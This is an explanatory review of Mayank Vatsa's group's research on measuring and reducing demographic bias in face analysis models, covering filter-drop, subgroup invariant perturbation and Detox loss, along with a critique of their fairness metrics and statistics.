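# Mayank Vatsa's work on reducing demographic bias in pre-trained face models

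## What is bias in a face model, and where did Vatsa's group look for it?

Mayank Vatsa is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur who works on biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from their faces and other bodily traits. With his colleague Richa Singh and several younger researchers, he studies why software that analyses faces works better for some demographic groups than for others, and how to reduce the difference. Three studies are central to that work. Attribute-aware filter-drop (2020) removes the parts of a network that carry information about ethnicity while the network learns to predict gender. Subgroup invariant perturbation (2021) adds one fixed pattern to every image without changing the network. The third study, also from 2021, tests whether blur, glare and other faults in a photograph cause differences in performance between groups.

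Vatsa has a doctorate from West Virginia University, according to his staff page, IIT Jodhpur's *Mayank Vatsa*, and is co-editor-in-chief of a leading journal in the field. Singh, also a professor at IIT Jodhpur, has a doctorate from the same university. Shruti Nagpal and Puspita Majumdar, who led the early papers, worked at IIIT-Delhi. The group also has ties to Facebook, a large developer of face software. IIT Jodhpur's *Sentinel-Bias Detection and Mitigation in Face Analysis* lists Facebook as a partner in a project that Singh led from October 2021, and three researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, later co-wrote the group's audit of face datasets.

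In this literature, a face model is biased when it works better for one subgroup than for another. A subgroup consists of people who share a value of a protected attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, or a combination of such values. *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (Nagpal, Singh and colleagues, 2019) recalls two well-known cases from 2018. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender and found that they made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The American Civil Liberties Union ran members of the US Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which was matching identities rather than guessing a trait, and it wrongly identified 28 of them as criminals.

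### How a face network learns its task

Most of these models are convolutional neural networks. Their basic unit is the filter, a small grid of numbers that slides across an image and gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it resembles a particular pattern. Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and deeper ones to larger arrangements such as an eye or the line of a jaw. Training produces these patterns by gradually adjusting the numbers until the network's outputs fit the labels on its training images.

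Training a face model from scratch takes a great many images, so researchers usually adapt a pre-trained network, one that has already learned from a large dataset. Majumdar, Chhabra and colleagues (2021) give a typical example in *Subgroup Invariant Perturbation for Unbiased Pre-Trained Model Prediction*. They began with VGGFace, which had learned to recognise about 2,600 people from 2.6 million photographs. They added two new layers and then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it further on smaller datasets with race or gender labels.

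Fine-tuning can introduce new bias. One of the datasets, LFWA, had 9,830 images of light-skinned people and 560 of dark-skinned people. The group fine-tuned a race predictor on LFWA and tested it on a different dataset. It labeled almost every face as light-skinned, misclassifying 0.04% of the light-skinned faces and 97.54% of the dark-skinned ones.

Race and gender prediction are examples of attribute prediction, in which the network assigns a face one of a few possible labels. Accuracy is the share of faces it labels correctly. Face verification determines whether two images show the same person. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, a program measures how similar the two lists are, and the system accepts the pair if the similarity passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts more genuine pairs but also more impostors. Researchers therefore tend to fix the false accept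 rate (the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts) at a figure such as 1%, and report how many genuine pairs the system accepts.

That convention is a problem for anyone studying fairness. *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* (Singh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which the best threshold differed between demographic groups. A deployed system with a single threshold may therefore accept more impostors in some groups than in others, and a table of genuine matches will not show this difference.

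### Measuring the gap

The group's usual yardstick is Degree of Bias (DoB), the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across subgroups:

DoB = std(Acc₁, Acc₂, …, Accₖ)

A score of zero means equal accuracy. The standard deviation has two common versions, and the group's published figures imply that it has used both. Suppose two subgroups differ in accuracy by *g* points. Each lies *g*/2 from their average, so the squared distances add up to *g*²/2. One version divides this sum by the number of subgroups, two, and takes the square root, which gives *g*/2. The other divides by one less than the number of subgroups, so the square root is *g*/√2.

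In the perturbation paper, a race predictor had error rates of 27.72% and 22.47% on two subgroups. The published DoB is 2.62, half the 5.25-point gap. *Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) gives the same DoB formula for face verification. With the eyes covered, one of its networks scored 98.13% on men and 92.00% on women, and the published DoB is 4.33, the 6.13-point gap divided by √2. A 10-point gap would thus give a DoB of 5.0 in the first paper and 7.1 in the second, so comparisons between the two should use the accuracies.

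DoB also doesn't measure how accurate the model is. A gender predictor in the perturbation paper was wrong on 43.23% of men and 42.88% of women in the CelebA dataset, little better than chance, but its DoB was only 0.17. The group devised a combined score partly for this reason. DoB also doesn't show which subgroup is worse off. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reported research by the company Fime and academic partners showing that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition.

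### The 2019 diagnosis

Before proposing remedies, the group tried to find out where the bias came from. Nagpal and colleagues drew on a finding from psychology that people tend to recognise faces of their own ethnic group more easily than those of others. A common explanation is limited exposure to other groups. The researchers reasoned that a network trained on one group's faces would behave like a person with such limited exposure.

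Vatsa's group ran 36 experiments on four networks, all on face recognition rather than attribute prediction. They trained LightCNN-9 from scratch. The other three were already pre-trained, LightCNN-29 on about 10 million images and ResNet-50 and SENet-50 on more than 13 million. The group used two datasets of photographs taken in controlled conditions, Multi-PIE for white faces (over 44,000 images of 336 people) and MORPH for Black faces (over 52,000 images of 10,409 people). They split each dataset by person, with 70% of the people for training and the rest for testing. They used a third dataset, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), only for testing. It contains images of both groups from the internet.

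The group later added a run trained on 236 people from each ethnic group and tested on 100 from each. The table includes this run and shows the percentage of genuine pairs accepted at a 1% false accept rate.

| Network | Training | Test images | White faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN-9 | White faces only | Controlled | 79.2 | 34.3 |
| LightCNN-9 | Black faces only | Controlled | 28.9 | 84.3 |
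| LightCNN-9 | Equal numbers of both | Controlled | 85.11 | 61.64 |
| LightCNN-29 | Large-scale pre-training | Controlled | 96.47 | 78.12 |
| ResNet-50 | Large-scale pre-training | Controlled | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| SENet-50 | Large-scale pre-training | Controlled | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| LightCNN-29 | Large-scale pre-training | RFW | 82.1 | 58.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Large-scale pre-training | RFW | 90.6 | 77.3 |
| SENet-50 | Large-scale pre-training | RFW | 90.4 | 76.4 |

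The first two rows show how badly a network can do on faces unlike those it was trained on. However, the white and Black faces came from different collections, so the network could have been failing on an unfamiliar dataset rather than an unfamiliar group. Nagpal and colleagues checked this with RFW, which was new to both networks. On its white faces, the network trained on Black faces did about 22% worse than the one trained on white faces. This supports the group effect, though the drop is much smaller than in the main test.

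Even with equal training data, an accuracy gap of more than 23 points remained, which the group treated as a sign of bias in the network. I would be more cautious about that figure, if only because the objection about datasets applies fully to it.

The white test faces all came from Multi-PIE, which varies lighting and expression, and the Black test faces all came from MORPH, which contains photographs of the same people taken over time. Two MORPH photographs of one person may be years apart, which makes them harder to match whatever the person's ethnicity.

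The RFW rows are a fairer comparison, since both groups' images come from the internet. ResNet-50 accepted 90.6% of genuine pairs of white faces and 77.3% of genuine pairs of Black faces. The 13.3-point gap gives a DoB of 6.65 under one convention and 9.4 under the other. The same network's gap was only 2.4 points on controlled photographs, so a model can appear nearly unbiased until it is tested on harder images.

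The researchers also mapped which parts of the face produced the strongest responses in each network. These were concentrated around the eyes in networks trained only on white faces, and around the nose, lips and chin in those trained only on Black faces. The pre-trained ResNet-50 and SENet-50 used almost the whole face, but fine-tuning on a single group narrowed the area again. Nagpal and colleagues saw a likeness to human perception, because psychologists had reported similar differences in the features people use. The maps are suggestive at best, but it is clear from the accuracy figures alone that a network trained on a narrow range of faces does poorly on faces outside that range.

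Some of the widest gaps were between age groups. ResNet-50 and SENet-50 accepted roughly 81–83% of genuine pairs for people aged 15 to 32, but under 45% for children up to 14. LightCNN-29 accepted 30.5% for the children and 66.03% for people aged 33 and over.

### Why balancing the data was not enough

Nagpal and colleagues concluded that large and varied training sets help but do not remove bias completely. Singh and colleagues cite similar evidence from a 2021 experiment by Matthew Gwilliam and co-authors, in which training on one particular racial subgroup gave less biased recognition than training on a balanced mix.

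Majumdar and colleagues point out in the perturbation paper that diverse datasets are hard to collect, and that retraining a network means updating millions of parameters. Someone who has only the finished model may not know what data it was trained on. These problems favour methods that work on the network's internal features, as filter-drop does, or on its input, as the perturbation does.

The 2019 study measured recognition, but the group tested its remedies, filter-drop and the perturbation, on gender and race prediction. Success on those tasks would not show that either method closes the verification gaps in the table.

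### How the group has framed the problem since

In their 2021 survey, Singh and colleagues describe four points where bias can enter: the dataset, image preparation, model training and the final prediction. During preparation, many recognition systems check the quality of a photograph before enrolling someone. The survey cites a study of four quality-checking algorithms that found bias by pose, ethnicity and age. A person could therefore be at a disadvantage before the recognition network processes their image.

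The survey also warns that making a model fairer may lower its accuracy for the subgroup it served best. A method that does only this is levelling down, because it narrows the gap without improving accuracy for any subgroup. *On bias and fairness in deep learning-based facial analysis*, a handbook chapter by Mittal, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), again reviewed the remedies and databases, along with the metrics for judging them.

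The group also examined an earlier step, finding the face in the picture. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2022) lacked suitable labels, so for *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* they collected images from the web and annotated more than ten attributes per face by hand. Four pre-trained detectors showed large differences in accuracy by gender and skin tone. Factors other than demography also contributed, which makes it harder to say what caused the differences.

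The group then turned to the datasets. Mittal, Thakral and colleagues (2023) scored 60 of them on fairness, privacy and regulatory compliance in *On Responsible Machine Learning Datasets with Fairness, Privacy, and Regulatory Norms*. The fairness score has three parts. Inclusivity is the share of a fixed list of subgroups that a dataset contains. For sex, the list is male, female and other, so a dataset labelled only male and female gets two thirds. Diversity measures how evenly the images are spread over the subgroups. Label reliability depends on whether people described themselves or annotators judged them by appearance.

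By this measure a balanced dataset is the fairest, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 work. Mittal and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and concede that balance does not guarantee equal performance. Their scores are best read as describing the data rather than predicting how a model trained on it will behave. Biometric Update's *University researchers tackle bias in facial recognition from several angles* reported that 52 of the audit's 60 datasets contained faces and the other eight chest X-rays, and that about 90% of the face datasets scored poorly. It also reported Vatsa's view that developers of a system for India should favour datasets that reflect the range of features and skin tones found there.

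The audit describes a "fairness–privacy paradox". Researchers need labels for ethnicity or gender to check whether a model is fair, but those labels can expose private information about the people in the photographs. The 2021 survey had already listed missing labels as an open problem for methods that reduce bias, since most of these methods need the labels during training.

Vatsa and his co-authors returned to this in March 2026, writing in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal et al., 2026) that dependence on protected attributes "severely limits" the use of existing methods. Their method instead uses a visible trait, such as a big nose, as a stand-in. It picks the trait for which the model's accuracy differs most between faces with and without it, then trains the network to separate the combinations of that trait and the one it has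 to predict. They hope the stand-in correlates with gender or age, which they use only for testing.

The method worked better on some attributes than on others. With one stand-in trait, accuracy at predicting "big nose" on LFWA rose from 77.93% to 82.99% for men and from 75.21% to 81.92% for women, which narrowed the gap between them. For "5 o'clock shadow", accuracy rose from 66.83% to 70.79% for men and stayed at 93.90% for women, leaving a gap of 23 points.

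## Does dropping the filters that detect ethnicity make gender prediction fairer?

Filter-drop made gender prediction slightly fairer in the group's own tests. It narrowed the accuracy gap between two ethnic groups in all eight settings, mostly by raising accuracy for the group that had been worse off. It is less clear whether the improvement came from removing information about ethnicity, which was the method's purpose.

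*Attribute Aware Filter-Drop for Bias Invariant Classification* (Nagpal, Singh and colleagues, 2020) addresses the concern that a network trained to predict gender also learns to detect ethnicity. If most of the women in the training data are White, for example, the network can learn to use features common in White faces as weak evidence for "female", and it will then make more mistakes on everyone else. The method finds the filters that respond to ethnicity and blocks their output from reaching the part of the network that predicts gender.

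### How filter-drop works

The group used a ResNet-50 network pre-trained on VGGFace2, a large face recognition dataset. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters. The network averages each filter's responses across the image, so a face becomes a list of 2,048 numbers, *y*.

Two branches read this list, each a single layer of weights. One predicts gender and the other predicts ethnicity. Training minimises the sum of their errors:

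L = L_gender + L_ethnicity

The method uses the ethnicity branch to find the filters that detect ethnicity. For each training image, it multiplies each of the branch's weights for the person's true ethnicity by the response of the matching filter, then ranks the products. The mask, *m*, has a 0 for the *n* filters with the largest products and a 1 for all the others. The gender branch receives *m* × *y*, the entry-by-entry product of the mask and the filter responses, so a dropped filter contributes nothing to the prediction.

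Suppose a network had only four filters and dropped one:

| Filter | Response | Weight for true ethnicity | Product | Mask | Passed to gender branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Filter B has the largest weight, but C responds three times as strongly, so the method drops C. If C was also useful for gender, dropping it could make gender prediction worse. With a gender weight of 0.3, losing C would lower the gender score by 0.9, and the other filters would have to make up the difference during further training.

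The group dropped 100 filters from the real network, about 5% of the total. Training lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. The group first chose the filters after ten epochs, updated the choice after each later epoch, and kept the final list for testing. They then removed the ethnicity branch, which was no longer needed. The finished model needs only a photograph, but training it requires updating the network and having an ethnicity label for every training image.

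One weakness of this design is that the ethnicity branch still reads all 2,048 filters, so training keeps pushing the shared layers to represent ethnicity. The method relies on that information ending up in the 100 filters that the mask hides, but the loss doesn't penalize the other 1,948 for carrying it too.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested gender prediction on UTKFace and FairFace, two varied image collections labeled by ethnicity. They ran separate experiments on Indian and White faces and on White and Asian faces. The training sets had 4,000 images for UTKFace and 13,000 for FairFace. Each ethnic group supplied half of the images in the balanced version, and the second group in each pair supplied 10% in the skewed version. The test sets had equal numbers of each ethnicity and gender.

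The baseline was the same network trained only on gender. The table gives the accuracy for the two groups in percent, in the order named.

| Training data | Dataset | Groups | Ordinary training | Filter-drop | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | UTKFace | Indian / White | 90.69 / 93.73 | 94.52 / 94.95 | 3.04 | 0.43 |
| Balanced | FairFace | Indian / White | 92.80 / 94.06 | 93.93 / 94.06 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
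| Balanced | UTKFace | White / Asian | 94.17 / 93.21 | 94.86 / 94.60 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Balanced | FairFace | White / Asian | 94.40 / 92.00 | 94.53 / 93.06 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| Skewed | UTKFace | Indian / White | 91.30 / 93.39 | 94.60 / 94.60 | 2.09 | 0.00 |
| Skewed | FairFace | Indian / White | 91.73 / 94.40 | 93.53 / 94.26 | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| Skewed | UTKFace | White / Asian | 94.17 / 91.91 | 94.62 / 93.82 | 2.26 | 0.80 |
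| Skewed | FairFace | White / Asian | 94.66 / 90.53 | 94.66 / 91.60 | 4.13 | 3.06 |

The average gap fell from 2.35 points to 0.86. Thirteen of the sixteen accuracies rose, two stayed the same and one fell by 0.14 points, so lower accuracy for the better-served groups does not explain the smaller gap.

Dropping the filters worked best in the skewed Indian and White test on UTKFace, where the gap vanished. It helped much less in the test in the last row, where accuracy on Asian faces rose by only about a point and a gap of 3 points remained. The claim in the paper's abstract that performance is similar across ethnic groups even with highly skewed training data is reasonable for the other three skewed settings, but not for that one.

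The baseline in the best case is also in some doubt. The table above gives it as 91.30% for Indian faces and 93.39% for White faces, but a later table from the research group has the two figures the other way round. The gap is the same size either way, but the swap changes which faces gained 3.3 points from filter-drop and which gained 1.2.

### How far the numbers support the claims

The measured accuracy gap was zero, but the test set was too small to rule out a real one. The test used 2,300 UTKFace images, 1,150 per ethnic group, and the network got 1,088 right in each group. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *N* images is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), or about 0.67 points here, and the standard error of the difference between two such accuracies is about 0.94 points. A true gap of nearly two points in either direction would be compatible with this result.

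The original gap of 2.09 points was only about two standard errors from zero. The evidence that filter-drop raised overall accuracy is stronger, since the network got 52 more faces right out of 2,300. The gap shrank in all eight settings, which also supports the method, but the settings share images, so they are not independent tests. The group reports one figure per setting, without repeated training runs, so these calculations leave out some of the uncertainty.

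The same problem affects the group's test of how many filters to drop, which used the skewed Indian and White data from UTKFace:

| Filters dropped | Indian faces (%) | White faces (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94.69 | 93.91 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 94.60 | 94.60 | 0.00 |
| 250 | 94.52 | 94.69 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 94.68 | 93.73 | 0.95 |
| 2,048 (all) | 50.00 | 50.00 | 0.00 |

The group's explanation is that dropping 50 filters leaves some ethnicity information behind, while dropping 500 loses information needed for gender. But the gaps at 50 and 500 filters are 0.78 and 0.95 points, no larger than one standard error, so the table does not clearly show which number is best. More interestingly, the network lost almost no accuracy when a quarter of its filters were dropped. Gender information was evidently spread over many filters, and ethnicity information may well be too.

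The group did not report whether ethnicity could still be read from the remaining filters, so filter-drop may have made the gender branch rely less on ethnicity without removing the ethnicity information. The usual check is to train a new classifier on those filters and see whether it predicts ethnicity better than chance. *PASS* (Dhar, 2021) addresses this kind of leakage directly, with a method that works on the lists of numbers an existing face recognition network produces.

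The group also calls the method model-agnostic and loss-agnostic, meaning it should work with other networks and training losses. That is plausible, since the method needs only a final list of features and a layer of weights on top. But the group tested it only on ResNet-50 with one classification loss.

### Is the extra task enough by itself?

Filter-drop adds an ethnicity branch and hides filters from the gender branch. The baseline had neither change, so the experiments cannot separate their effects. A network with both branches and no dropped filters would have been a useful control.

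In the 2021 paper *Attention Aware Debiasing for Unbiased Model Prediction*, Majumdar, Singh and Vatsa trained gender predictors with and without an added ethnicity or age task. When nothing suppressed the protected attribute, the extra task widened the gap in all four comparisons. The study used a different network, with frozen convolutional layers, but the result suggests that filter-drop's benefit did not come from the second branch alone.

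Their own method replaces the on-or-off mask with a sliding scale. Two small networks sit on top of a frozen, pre-trained LightCNN-29. For each feature, one outputs a number between 0 and 1 for its importance to gender, *o*ₘ, and the other does the same for the protected attribute, *o*ₛ. The gender branch receives

*v*ₘ = *o*ₘ × (1 − *o*ₛ) × *v*

where *v* is the original feature. A feature of 3.0 with a gender score of 0.9 and an ethnicity score of 0.8 shrinks to 0.54. If its ethnicity score were 0.1, it would keep a value of 2.43. The method still needs labels for the protected attribute during training, but it leaves the convolutional layers alone, which makes it cheaper than filter-drop.

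On UTKFace, the gender predictors had these accuracies:

| Method | White faces (%) | Asian faces (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.50 | 87.00 | 5.50 |
| Added ethnicity task only | 81.37 | 87.50 | 6.13 |
| Diversity block | 81.88 | 83.88 | 2.00 |
| Attention-aware debiasing | 85.37 | 88.12 | 2.75 |

The diversity block, an earlier method from Vatsa's group, attaches an extra trainable block to a pre-trained model. It has the smallest gap and therefore the best Degree of Bias, but almost entirely because accuracy on Asian faces fell by 3.12 points, while accuracy on White faces rose by 0.38. Most people would prefer attention-aware debiasing, which left a slightly larger gap but was more accurate for both groups.

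On MORPH, the collection of controlled photographs from the 2019 study, the method reversed the accuracy gap between White and Black faces. Accuracy rose from 92.51% to 96.04% on White faces and from 94.20% to 94.77% on Black faces. Degree of Bias, which measures the gap regardless of which group is ahead, still fell.

Another limit is that a method can help a subgroup on average and still harm some of the people in it. On UTKFace, accuracy for older people rose from 86.12% to 87.50% overall, but it rose by more than four points for older women and fell from 84.0% to 82.5% for older men. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, write that no mitigation method succeeds consistently, and suggest that the choice of subgroups may be a key reason.

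### Detox loss and levelling down

Filter-drop and attention-aware debiasing both depend on labels that developers may not have. Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Detox Loss*, tried to manage without them. Their method adds up to three terms to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_classification + λ₁L_exclusion + λ₂L_inclusion + λ₃L_distillation

The exclusion term first sorts the network's features into clusters. If a cluster contains mostly women and a few men, the men may be there because they share some other trait with the women, such as ethnicity. The loss pulls the men's features towards the average for men, without requiring the shared trait to be identified.

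The inclusion term pulls all the features towards their overall average to stop separate ethnic clusters from forming. The distillation term is used only when training starts from a pre-trained network. It keeps the network's intermediate features close to those of a pre-trained copy, to preserve what the network learned in pre-training.

That difference in starting point seems to matter a great deal. These are gender prediction results on UTKFace with the second group supplying 10% of the training images:

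| Network | Groups | Ordinary training (%) | Detox loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN-29, from scratch | Indian / White | 88.78 / 84.78 | 84.34 / 85.82 |
| LightCNN-29, from scratch | White / Asian | 86.95 / 82.34 | 83.21 / 82.43 |
| LightCNN-29, pre-trained | Indian / White | 91.30 / 93.73 | 94.08 / 94.00 |
| LightCNN-29, pre-trained | White / Asian | 94.60 / 90.78 | 94.43 / 94.17 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained | White / Asian | 94.17 / 91.91 | 94.52 / 93.56 |

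The second row is a clear case of levelling down. The gap fell from 4.61 points to 0.78 because the model made 43 more mistakes on White faces and one fewer on Asian faces, with 1,150 test faces in each group. The first row is only a little better, with accuracy falling 4.44 points for Indian faces and rising 1.04 for White faces.

The pre-trained networks behaved quite differently. In the fourth row, accuracy rose by 3.39 points on Asian faces and fell by only 0.17 on White faces. Training from scratch does not always lead to levelling down either. When the from-scratch network predicted age group instead of gender, its accuracy improved on both White faces (60.11% to 61.81%) and Asian faces (55.0% to 61.93%), though from a low base.

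On pre-trained ResNet-50, Detox loss did about as well as filter-drop, which scored 94.62% on White faces and 93.82% on Asian faces. Their scores differed by the equivalent of one White face and three Asian faces. If this holds elsewhere, there is little reason to collect ethnicity labels for training. Developers would still need some for testing, because the results depend on the weights of the loss's three terms. In one check on pre-trained LightCNN-29, the accuracy gap between groups was 0.26 points with the chosen weights and 3.04 points with a much smaller weight on the exclusion term.

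For this method, the group did measure how far the features still depended on skin shade, the protected attribute. They tested it on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which has 1,270 faces labelled by skin shade, using distance correlation, which is zero when two things are independent. Detox loss scored 0.22, so its features were still not independent of skin shade. A rival method removed more of the protected information, scoring 0.18, but its gender predictions were less accurate, at 91.4% against 96.1% for Detox loss.

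### Majumdar's two alternatives

Majumdar's thesis, *Overcoming biases and injuries* (2024), describes two further training methods. The first, uniform misclassification loss, which she published with Vatsa and Singh in 2023, focuses training on whichever subgroup currently has the most errors. It aims to lower error rates and even them out, and it requires labels for the protected attribute. The second uses a visible trait, such as a big nose, in place of those labels.

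The stand-in method did nearly as well as a version trained with real gender labels. On CelebA, an ordinary model that predicted whether someone had grey hair was 93.18% accurate for men and 99.10% for women. Accuracy rose to 95.91% and 99.26% with one stand-in trait, and to 96.02% and 99.28% with gender labels.

Majumdar and colleagues attribute the stand-in trait's effect to its correlation with gender. For grey hair, though, the correlation was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap still fell by more than two fifths. The stand-in does seem to help, since a control trained the same way without any extra trait had larger gaps. But it may help by giving the network more varied examples to separate, whether or not the trait has much to do with gender.

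### When does the ethnic mix of the training data matter?

Skewed training data had inconsistent effects on the ordinary models in the filter-drop experiments. On FairFace, cutting the White share of the training images from half to a tenth barely changed accuracy on White faces, which went from 94.06% to 94.40%. The same cut in the Asian share lowered accuracy on Asian faces from 92.00% to 90.53%.

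Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, suggest that such differences arise because the mix matters mainly when a pre-trained network represents two subgroups differently. If the network's features for White women and Asian women are nearly the same, what a model learns from one group will carry over to the other.

They prove a version of this for a network whose features stay fixed while a classifier on top learns the new task. Let ε be the largest difference between two subgroups in the probability of any set of feature values, among people with the same true label. Now train two classifiers on datasets that differ only in their mix of subgroups. For any subgroup *a*,

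|Acc₁(*a*) − Acc₂(*a*)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

The reasoning is simplest when the subgroups have the same mix of labels, because each classifier's accuracy on a subgroup is then within ε of its overall accuracy. The two classifiers' accuracies on a subgroup can therefore differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracies. With ε at 0.01 and overall accuracies half a point apart, a subgroup's accuracy could change by at most 2.5 points. When ε is large, the bound allows almost any change.

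The experiments covered coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, but not faces. The researchers varied a subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% and found that this share affected accuracy more when the network separated the subgroups more. This also held when they retrained whole networks, a case the proof does not cover. In two large X-ray models, balancing the data by gender or race made little difference, while balancing by the type of X-ray view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points.

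Attention-aware debiasing most closely matches the conditions of the proof, because its convolutional layers are frozen. In a plot of the features from those layers for MORPH, White and Black faces form clearly separate clusters. This suggests a large ε, so the proof does not guarantee that the ethnic mix is unimportant there. The clusters overlap after the attention modules.

Filter-drop could be tested in the same way. If it works as intended, the 1,948 filters that reach the gender branch should separate ethnic groups less well than the full set of 2,048, and the gender branch should depend less on the mix of its training data.

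## Can one fixed change to every image correct a model that is left untouched?

One fixed change to every image can, to a large extent, correct an untouched model. In all 18 of the group's tests, adding one learned pattern to every photograph lowered a frozen model's average error and narrowed the gap between subgroups. In 13 of those tests, the error fell for both subgroups. It is much less clear that the pattern works better than simpler remedies, partly because of the score the group used to compare methods.

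Adversarial attacks add small, computed changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. In subgroup invariant perturbation (SIP), Majumdar and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to make the network more accurate. The same four researchers had already tried this without a fairness aim in *Data Fine-tuning* (Chhabra, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018). They learned one pattern per dataset and raised a smile detector's accuracy on the LFW dataset from 76.18% to 82.42%.

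### How SIP learns the pattern

The pattern, *N*, is a grid of 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each, the same size as the input image. That makes 12,288 numbers, which all start at zero. For an image *X*, the network receives

T = ½(tanh(X + N) + 1)

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so *T* always lies between 0 and 1, as pixel values must.

As printed, this formula changes the image even when the pattern is zero. A black pixel (0) becomes 0.50 and a white one (1) becomes about 0.88, so the picture turns pale and loses contrast. No value of *N* restores the contrast, because even the best choice, −0.5, squeezes pixels into the range from 0.27 to 0.73. A test with the pattern held at zero would have shown how much of SIP's effect comes from the formula alone.

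Training adds the pattern to a batch of 500 to 1,000 labelled images, runs them through the frozen network and calculates a loss for each subgroup:

Loss = (1/q) Σ max(0, 1 − pᵢ)

Here *q* is the number of images from the subgroup and *pᵢ* is the probability the network gives to the correct label for image *i*. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the "max" has no effect, and the loss is one minus the average probability of the correct label. The program then computes how each input pixel affects the loss and adjusts only the pattern.

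*Data Fine-tuning* used the same loss but averaged it over all images and added a term to preserve the image's appearance. Averaging within each subgroup matters when one subgroup is small. Dark-skinned people would have only about 5% of the weight in an ordinary average over LFWA's race-labelled images, but they have half of it if the two subgroup losses count equally.

The paper describes SIP as minimising the group's fairness score, but the printed loss only raises the probability of correct answers and does not compare the subgroups. Any narrowing of the gap between them is a by-product of giving a neglected subgroup more weight.

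The group calls SIP computationally efficient because fine-tuning updates 0.52 million parameters, about 43 times as many as SIP. That figure is roughly the size of the two layers the group added on top of the network. Training those layers requires gradients only near the top, whereas training SIP requires gradients through the whole network, back to the pixels. SIP therefore has far fewer parameters to store, but each training step may well take more computation than fine-tuning.

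### How the combined score works

Precise Subgroup Equivalence (PSE) averages three quantities, and lower is better:

PSE = ((1 − DI) + AFR + DoB) / 3

Average False Rate (AFR) is the mean of the false positive and false negative rates. Degree of Bias (DoB) is the standard deviation of accuracy across subgroups. Disparate Impact (DI) is normally the ratio between two groups' chances of receiving a particular prediction, but the published figures match the ratio of the lower accuracy to the higher one. That makes more sense here, because a model that called everyone light-skinned would look perfectly fair by the usual definition.

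The race predictor trained on LFWA came close to doing that on UTKFace, with errors of 0.04% on light-skinned faces and 97.54% on dark-skinned ones. Its accuracies were therefore 99.96% and 2.46%, and the score works out as follows:

- 1 − DI = 1 − 2.46/99.96, or 97.53% as published
- AFR = 48.78%, the average of the two error rates
- DoB = 48.75%, half the gap
- PSE = (97.53 + 48.78 + 48.75) / 3 = 65.02%

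The formula becomes simpler when the two subgroups are also the two classes the model predicts, as in the paper's main tests. Call the lower error rate *e₁* and the higher one *e₂*. AFR is (*e₁* + *e₂*)/2 and DoB is (*e₂* − *e₁*)/2, so they add up to *e₂*. This leaves

PSE = ⅓ × (1 − lower accuracy/higher accuracy + e₂)

The better-served group's accuracy now appears only in the ratio, and raising that accuracy makes the score worse. Suppose a model has error rates of 10% and 30% for two groups, which give a PSE of 17.4%. If the first group's error rate also rose to 30%, PSE would improve to 10.0%, although the model would be worse for that group and no better for the other.

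Tossing a coin would score 16.7%, since both error rates would be 50%. The race predictor trained on MORPH did worse when tested on UTKFace, scoring 17.60%, even though it was right about three quarters of the time.

### What the experiments found

The group fine-tuned separate versions of VGGFace to predict race or gender on MORPH, UTKFace, LFWA and, for gender only, CelebA. They then applied each version to the other datasets, learning a pattern from the new dataset's training images and testing it on separate images.

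They compared SIP with ordinary fine-tuning, filter-drop and a multi-task network from *Mitigating Bias in Gender, Age and Ethnicity Classification* (Das, Dantcheva and Bremond, 2018). That network predicts gender, age and ethnicity together and adjusts the weight of each task as it trains. It won a 2018 competition on bias in face analysis.

For race prediction, the table gives the error rates on light-skinned and dark-skinned faces, in percent.

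| Tested on | Model trained on | Untouched | Fine-tuned | Multi-task | Filter-drop | SIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | MORPH | 33.95 / 18.61 | 4.85 / 46.37 | 29.66 / 13.32 | 27.95 / 16.16 | 14.55 / 19.74 |
| UTKFace | LFWA | 0.08 / 97.45 | 3.55 / 53.44 | 31.55 / 14.50 | 26.78 / 14.84 | 15.42 / 25.16 |
| MORPH | UTKFace | 0.31 / 86.45 | 6.04 / 1.85 | 3.32 / 5.99 | 4.13 / 5.76 | 2.47 / 4.91 |
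| MORPH | LFWA | 0.00 / 98.11 | 7.09 / 1.73 | 2.07 / 7.96 | 3.22 / 6.54 | 1.31 / 4.46 |
| LFWA | UTKFace | 19.85 / 63.86 | 0.71 / 81.76 | 32.04 / 24.92 | 35.62 / 28.78 | 8.56 / 22.11 |
| LFWA | MORPH | 81.95 / 2.11 | 1.47 / 78.25 | 32.61 / 27.02 | 32.69 / 26.32 | 8.75 / 23.16 |

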